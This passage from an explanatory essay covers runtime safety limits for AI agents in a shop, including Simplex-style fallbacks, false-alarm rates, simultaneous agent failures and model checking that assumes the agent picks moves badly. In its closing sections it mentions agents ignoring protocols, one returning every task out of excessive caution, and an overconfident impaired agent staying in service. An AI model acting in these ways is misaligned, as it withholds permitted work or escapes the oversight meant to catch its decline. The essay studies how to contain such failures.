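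Tomašev and colleagues recommend immediate termination or a call to a person after a failure in a critical, irreversible task. Termination would be the wrong choice halfway through a database migration. The owner could add a mode in which the agent may only finish or reverse the current step, but a badly impaired agent may be unable to do either.

Simplex deals with this by switching to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, describe finding the states from which that controller can recover as a key step in deciding when to switch. Engineers can calculate these states for an aircraft from its equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for a half-edited program, so the shop would have to define safe stopping points by hand. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift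 in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt these methods to language-model agents as an open question, since such agents can fail through bad reasoning or by ignoring a protocol.

The fallback can also be out of date. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage may change how a system behaves, so that a controller designed for the undamaged system no longer works. In the shop, a script that restores last month's payment code may fail if the database has changed. Engineers should test the fallback as regularly as they test the agent.

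A series of safe steps can still make the larger goal impossible. Most runtime checks on vehicles concern immediate dangers such as collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which adds a check that the vehicle can still complete its mission. If the shop's old payment provider closes tomorrow, postponing the migration is safe tonight but leaves the shop unable to take payments in the morning.

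### False alarms and simultaneous failures

An agent that steps down at every alarm will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong. In the earlier CUSUM example, an agent that took 20 test tasks a day had a false alarm about every 100 days. A fleet of 100 such agents would have about one a day. If the 40-task test for restoring service takes two days, false alarms will keep about two agents out of full service on average. If each agent has to wait two weeks for an engineer, the average rises to about 12. Faster tests for restoring service therefore help as much as fewer alarms.

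Several agents may also stop working at once. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, and some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026).

Calculations that treat failures as independent underestimate the risk of all the agents failing at once. If each of the shop's three agents is independently out of service on 5% of days, all three will be out on the same day about once in 22 years (0.05<sup>3</sup> = 0.0125% of days). But if they use the same model, one bad update could stop all three next week. The limits would work as intended, but the engineers would suddenly have to do all the tasks themselves.

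The nuclear industry has a similar concern. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience in which the main worry was software faults shared by identical copies, and the usual defense was to use different designs. The shop could run one agent on another company's model and update the agents on different days. It could also decide in advance which returned tasks the engineers will do first. Capping how many agents may step down would be a mistake, because it would force impaired agents to keep working.

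### The judgment behind each move

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to use model checking on an agent without having to understand how its language model works. The approach treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a system with a finite number of states. The model checker accounts for every permitted move the agent could choose at any time, so the result holds even if the agent always chooses badly.

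This also means that changing the model should not invalidate the check. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation the main promise of such designs, but warns that a common way of certifying them violates the conditions it requires. For example, if the harness used the language model's own risk estimate to decide which moves to permit, a new model could change what the harness allows.

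Because of this independence, the check doesn't measure whether a move is wise. An agent that returns every payment task out of excessive caution satisfies the four limits, and so does an overconfident agent that never returns one. The shop's agent, misled by its outdated note, would stay in full service until outside evidence revealed its decline.
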